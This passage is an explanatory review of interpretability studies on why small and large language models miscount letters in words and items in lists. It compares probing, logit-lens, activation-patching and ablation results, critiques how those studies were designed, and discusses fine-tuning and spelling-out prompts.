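Probe accuracy depended on the token position. In Qwen 2.5 3B, probes on single tokens in the early layers predicted the number of target letters in the token with more than 90 percent accuracy. At the last token of the word, where the model could have combined information from all the word's tokens, probes predicted the count for the whole word with over 80 percent accuracy. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, accuracy stayed below 80 percent. Some of the information therefore seems to be lost between the word and the answer.

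These figures are not directly comparable with the models' 33 percent. The probes learned from thousands of labeled examples, and their task was easier for some letters. For a rare letter such as "q", if zero and one are the only counts that are common enough, a guess is right half the time. The published averages combine all the letters.

A linear probe may also compute a count that the model does not, because the probe takes a weighted sum of the activations. If the activations at the end of "strawberry" separately encode the number of r's in "str" (one), "aw" (none) and "berry" (two), a probe that weights them equally produces 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, even if the model never added them.

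Each probe also counts a letter fixed in advance, whereas the model has to get the letter from the question. Models store some of a word's spelling whether or not the prompt is about spelling, so the probe for r could be getting its count from that stored spelling. A researcher could check this by applying the r probe to prompts about the number of e's in "strawberry". If the probe still gives three, the activations at that point contain the spelling, and the probe's success is no evidence that the model has computed an answer.

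Researchers often test probes with a control task, replacing the labels with random ones that a probe can only memorize. Datta and colleagues left this out because their test words were new, which they believed made memorization impossible. But, as with Acharya and colleagues' probes, a new word can contain tokens that also occurred in the training words, such as "berry" in "blueberry". Random labels also wouldn't reveal shortcuts such as word length. A more useful baseline would be a program given only the length and tokens of each word, since only the probe's advantage over that program needs explaining.

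### A provisional answer from each layer

The model converts its final layer's activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the activations of earlier layers, which gives a provisional answer for each layer.

Datta and colleagues applied the lens to about 100 prompts that the model had answered wrongly. They tracked this difference from layer to layer:

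gap = P(the answer the model gave) − P(the correct answer).

Besides its attention heads, each layer has a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the gap grew by about 4 percentage points in the second-to-last layer's feed-forward block, 9 points in the last layer's attention heads and 8 points in the last layer's feed-forward block. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all of the growth, about 7.5 points, came from the last feed-forward block. The researchers call this suppression of the correct answer.

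However, the analysis included only wrong answers, and in a wrong answer the wrong number must be ahead of the correct one by the final layer. In the early layers, the lens usually shows no number, so the gap between the two starts near zero. It must then grow, probably in the late layers. In Venkatesh's study of repeated words, a number first became the top candidate between 75 and 88 percent of the way through the layers.

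The gap can even grow while the correct answer becomes more likely. In this invented example, the correct count is 3:

| | Probability of "1" | Probability of "3" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 1% | 1% | 0 points |
| Last layer | 50% | 20% | 30 points |

The correct answer is 20 times as probable at the end as in the middle, yet the measure records 30 points of suppression.

The result for Llama is weaker still, because its answers were close to random. If a model's preference among three numbers is mostly noise, selecting its wrong answers also selects the cases where the noise favored a wrong number. A gap of a few points would then appear even if no component worked against the correct count.

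A better test would include both right and wrong answers, track the probability of the correct count by itself, and separately analyze words whose correct count is 1. If the same late components raise the probability of "1" for those words as well, they are promoting a stock answer, whether or not the model has computed a count.

In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) used the lens on a mix of right and wrong answers from a different task, in which Qwen3-8B had to count the animals of one kind in a short passage. Across 500 prompts, the lens's accuracy peaked at 41.6 percent at layer 26 of 36 and was 38.6 percent at the final layer, a net loss of only three points. If late suppression caused most of the errors, the loss should have been much larger, unless the earlier layers held the count in a form that the lens can't read.

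### Copying activations between runs

Probes and the logit lens only observe the model. Activation patching changes what it computes:

1. Run the model on a "clean" prompt, such as "The number of a's in apple is", and save the activations.
2. Run it on a "corrupted" prompt with a different answer, such as "The number of a's in ada is".
3. Repeat the run on the corrupted prompt, but replace one activation with the saved one from the clean prompt.
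4. Measure how far the model's preference moves back toward the clean prompt's answer, which is 1.

Datta and colleagues measured preference as the score of the correct number for the clean prompt minus the average score of its two main rivals. The share restored is then

(patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted).

A value of 1 means that the copied activation restored the whole preference, and a negative value means that it made matters worse.

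Information from the word and the target letter reached later positions from the middle layers onward, but no attention head specialized in carrying it. Many places each made a small contribution, mostly below 5 percent. This fits the drop in probe accuracy between the word and the end of the prompt. The researchers suggest that such scattered information may not combine properly at the final token.

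One head in Qwen 2.5 3B had a negative effect of 10 to 15 percent, which Datta and colleagues take as support for suppression in the final layer. But they label the head as layer 32, and Venkatesh reports that the model has 36 layers, so the head may not be in the final layer.

The choice of prompts also limits what patching can show here. The researchers kept only pairs in which the model favored the correct number on the clean prompt. That makes sense for tracing how a model reaches a right answer, but it excludes the clean prompts on which the model clearly failed. For a model that nearly always answers "1", 1 was presumably the correct answer to many of the remaining clean prompts.

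The most direct test of suppression is to disable the late components and check whether the correct count appears. Datta and colleagues didn't run this test, but other researchers have run it with lists.

### Repeated words

In Venkatesh's test from May 2026, five small Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models had to count repeated words, which doesn't require retrieving any letters. Three of the five still failed. Given ten repetitions of "apple" separated by spaces, Llama 3.2 1B answered 8 and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14.

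The smaller Llama also answered 8 when the list consisted of ten a's or ten X's. Each letter was visible and had its own token, so tokens hiding the spelling can't explain the error. The model counted ten 1's and ten 0's correctly, but counted ten 7's as nine.

Venkatesh's probes recovered the number of repetitions almost perfectly from the activations of the models that failed. He concludes that these models have a routing failure, in which a feed-forward block 85 to 93 percent of the way through the layers overwrites a correct count with a fixed wrong answer.

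The probe result is weaker than it looks because the probe may have read the length of the prompt instead of the count. Venkatesh fitted each probe to only 13 prompts, which were identical except that the word occurred between 3 and 15 times, so a higher count also meant a longer prompt. Adding different amounts of unrelated text to the prompts would separate length from count.

The provisional answers also raise doubts about whether the models had a correct count to overwrite. In Llama 3.2 1B, the answer on entering the critical block was 12 for every list of 8 to 15 words, so for ten words the block replaced one wrong answer with another. In Llama 3.2 3B, the answer on entering the block was 10 for lists of 10, 11 and 12 words, which is correct only for the 10-word list.

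Venkatesh then disabled the blocks. In the smaller model, he set the block's output to zero. In the larger one, he also tried replacing the block's output with its average for lists of different words. The table shows the answers.

| Repetitions in the list | Llama 3.2 1B, unchanged | Llama 3.2 1B, block set to zero | Llama 3.2 3B, block replaced by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
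| 10 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 |

In Llama 3.2 1B, disabling the block never corrected a wrong answer, and it made the one right answer wrong. The block influences the answer, but there is no sign that it suppresses a correct count. The larger model supports Venkatesh's explanation much better, since its answers tracked the true number to within one. But this result depended on how he disabled the block. When he set it to zero instead, the model still answered 14 for three of the six lists.

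### Does the model use the count that a probe can read?

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* includes several of the controls that the letter-counting study lacks. The researchers asked seven models to count the items in lists of 3 to 15 common words. When a model answered wrongly, a probe could still read the correct count in 85 to 96 percent of cases. Probes trained on shuffled labels were right about 7 percent of the time. A probe trained to read the model's own answer was right in only 40 to 76 percent of the cases where that answer was wrong, so the correct count was easier to read than the answer the model was about to give.

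The researchers also point out that a large number of cases with a correct probe and a wrong answer proves little by itself. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the probe was right 92.3 percent of the time and the model 70.4 percent. If the two were unrelated, the probe would be right and the model wrong in

0.923 × (1 − 0.704) ≈ 0.27,

or 27 percent of lists. The actual figure was 25 percent. The probe's accuracy on the wrong answers, compared with its controls, is the better evidence.

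When the researchers trained a probe on lists of 3 to 10 words and tested it on lists of 11 to 15, its predictions flattened out near ten and were all wrong, so the probes were not reading a count that extends to any length.

Changing the late layers did not reveal a general store of correct answers either. In Qwen 2.5 32B, reversing the output of a late feed-forward block and halving its strength corrected 84 answers but spoiled 182 that had been right. If the block only suppressed correct counts, so many right answers would not depend on it. In Gemma 2 27B, which makes similar mistakes on lists of odd length, the same change corrected only about 5 percent of the failures, compared with 20 percent in Qwen.

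*Count Me If You Can* (2026) gives more support to the idea that late layers interfere with the correct count. In two models of about 30 billion parameters, the correct count could still be read from inside the model when the answer was wrong, and weakening late feed-forward blocks improved the answers for high counts. The models' activations for neighboring high counts were also three to six times closer together than those for neighboring low counts, which made high counts harder to tell apart. Late interference is therefore plausible for long lists, but it may not explain errors on "strawberry", which has only three r's.

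Dai and Fan ran the clearest test of whether models use the count that a probe can read from their activations. In six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, they changed the part of the activations at the last prompt token from which a probe could read the number of items. The answer almost never changed. When they copied in the whole final-layer activation from another prompt, the model began its reply with that prompt's answer, even after they had set the readable count back to its original value. The count that the probe read at this position therefore did not determine the answer.

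Dai and Fan had more success when they intervened earlier in the computation. Shifting the count at the positions of the items, halfway through the layers, moved the answer in three of the six models. So some models do use count information of this kind, though not at the point where many probing studies look for it. Dai and Fan also found that once a list was too long for a model, no layer they examined held the exact count, though the early layers still held the list's approximate length.

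### A count that the output cannot read

Garcia proposes a different reason why a model might fail to use its count. To score a possible answer such as "3", the model compares its final activations with that token's weight vector. Garcia found that the direction in which the activations change as the count rises is almost perpendicular to the weight vectors for the digits 1 to 9. The count would then have little effect on the digits' scores, even if no late component suppressed it.

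Garcia's tests of Qwen3-8B included letter counting. When the model could choose only among the nine digits, it was right 49.3 percent of the time, while a probe reached 96.8 percent. Garcia then retrained only the nine rows for the digits, which raised the model's accuracy to 98.0 percent.

The nine retrained rows of weights amount to another linear probe, because they were trained on labeled counts. The result confirms that the count is readable at the end of the computation, but it doesn't show that the original model had finished computing it. The result also depends on restricting the answers to digits. With the whole vocabulary available, rows trained for that purpose gave the right letter count 57.7 percent of the time. In the animal task, the retrained rows produced no correct answers when the model wrote freely. Retraining part of the attention in every layer worked better there,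 and with letters it led to 51.2 percent correct answers in free text.

The angle also doesn't predict when a model will fail. On everyday prompts about things such as birds, tools and books, Qwen3-8B chose the right digit 88.7 percent of the time, even though the count direction was just as close to perpendicular. Poor alignment alone therefore can't explain the failures.

### Teaching GPT-4o to count r's

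If a model already has the information it needs, a little training might be enough to make it use it. Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, trained GPT-4o further to count the r's in 7,790 English words and tested it on 7,790 others. Its error rate fell from 15.25 to 0.74 percent. They also trained separate versions on a's and m's and tested each version on all three letters. The table shows the error rates in percent.

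| Version of GPT-4o | Counting r | Counting a | Counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.25 | 12.98 | 11.77 |
| Trained on r | 0.74 | 12.61 | 1.60 |
| Trained on a | 8.42 | 0.44 | 4.85 |
| Trained on m | 5.28 | 13.00 | 0.55 |

Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learned how many r's each token contains. The test words were new, but many of their tokens presumably also occurred in the training words, so this could explain the improvement on r. It doesn't explain why the version trained on r also made far fewer mistakes with m. The training examples gave no counts of m, so GPT-4o probably already contained a good deal of information about where m's occur and learned to use it.

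The results for "a" don't fit this explanation. A general improvement in using stored letters should have lowered the error rate for "a" too, but training on r or m hardly changed it. GPT-4o may store less information about which tokens contain a's, or it may miscount them because they repeat more often. Error rates broken down by the number of a's in each word would help distinguish these possibilities, but Conde and colleagues report only totals.

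Training may also have changed how the model answered. For example, the model could have learned which counts are common, or stopped answering "1" when the letter was absent. Such changes would reduce errors for several letters without improving the model's knowledge of spelling. Conde and colleagues don't give the wording of their prompt or say whether GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, so the experiment can't distinguish better counting from a change in how the model answered.

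### What spelling would do for such a model

A model might have the right letters, or even the right count, in its activations but give a default answer such as "1" when asked directly. A prompt that makes it spell out the word with a running total could still correct the error, because the model would copy the last total it wrote. To answer directly, it would have to turn the count in its activations into a number in the same forward pass that favors the default answer.

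*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* shows that writing can help in this way even when every item is visible from the start. Three models that often miscounted lists became almost perfect when the prompt told them to enumerate the items before answering. Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B were right for 98 to 100 percent of the lists. OLMo 2 32B, which had been wrong most of the time, was right for every even-length list and 97 percent of odd-length lists. Enumerating the items gave the models another way to reach the count without adding any information about the list.

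An improvement from separating letters is ambiguous for a similar reason. The commas that corrected Llama 3.2 3B's count of repeated words also changed the effect of the late block that had pushed the model toward 14, so that it pushed the model away from 14. Line breaks and vertical bars had the same effect. Typing "s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y" makes the letters visible but also changes the format, and the new format may simply not trigger a stock answer. However, no separator helped Llama 3.2 1B, and Venkatesh's results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B conflict. Commas corrected the count in his main comparison, but no separator did in a later test.

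Rabe and colleagues improved direct counting by adding each token's spelling to its embedding, so some direct errors can't be failures to use letters the model already has.

An experiment could compare the two explanations by having a model spell a large set of words and then, in separate conversations, asking it for direct counts of their letters. If missing letters cause most of the wrong counts, the errors should be concentrated in words the model misspells. If the model has the letters but gives a stock answer, it should miscount words it can spell about as often as words of the same length and correct count that it misspells.
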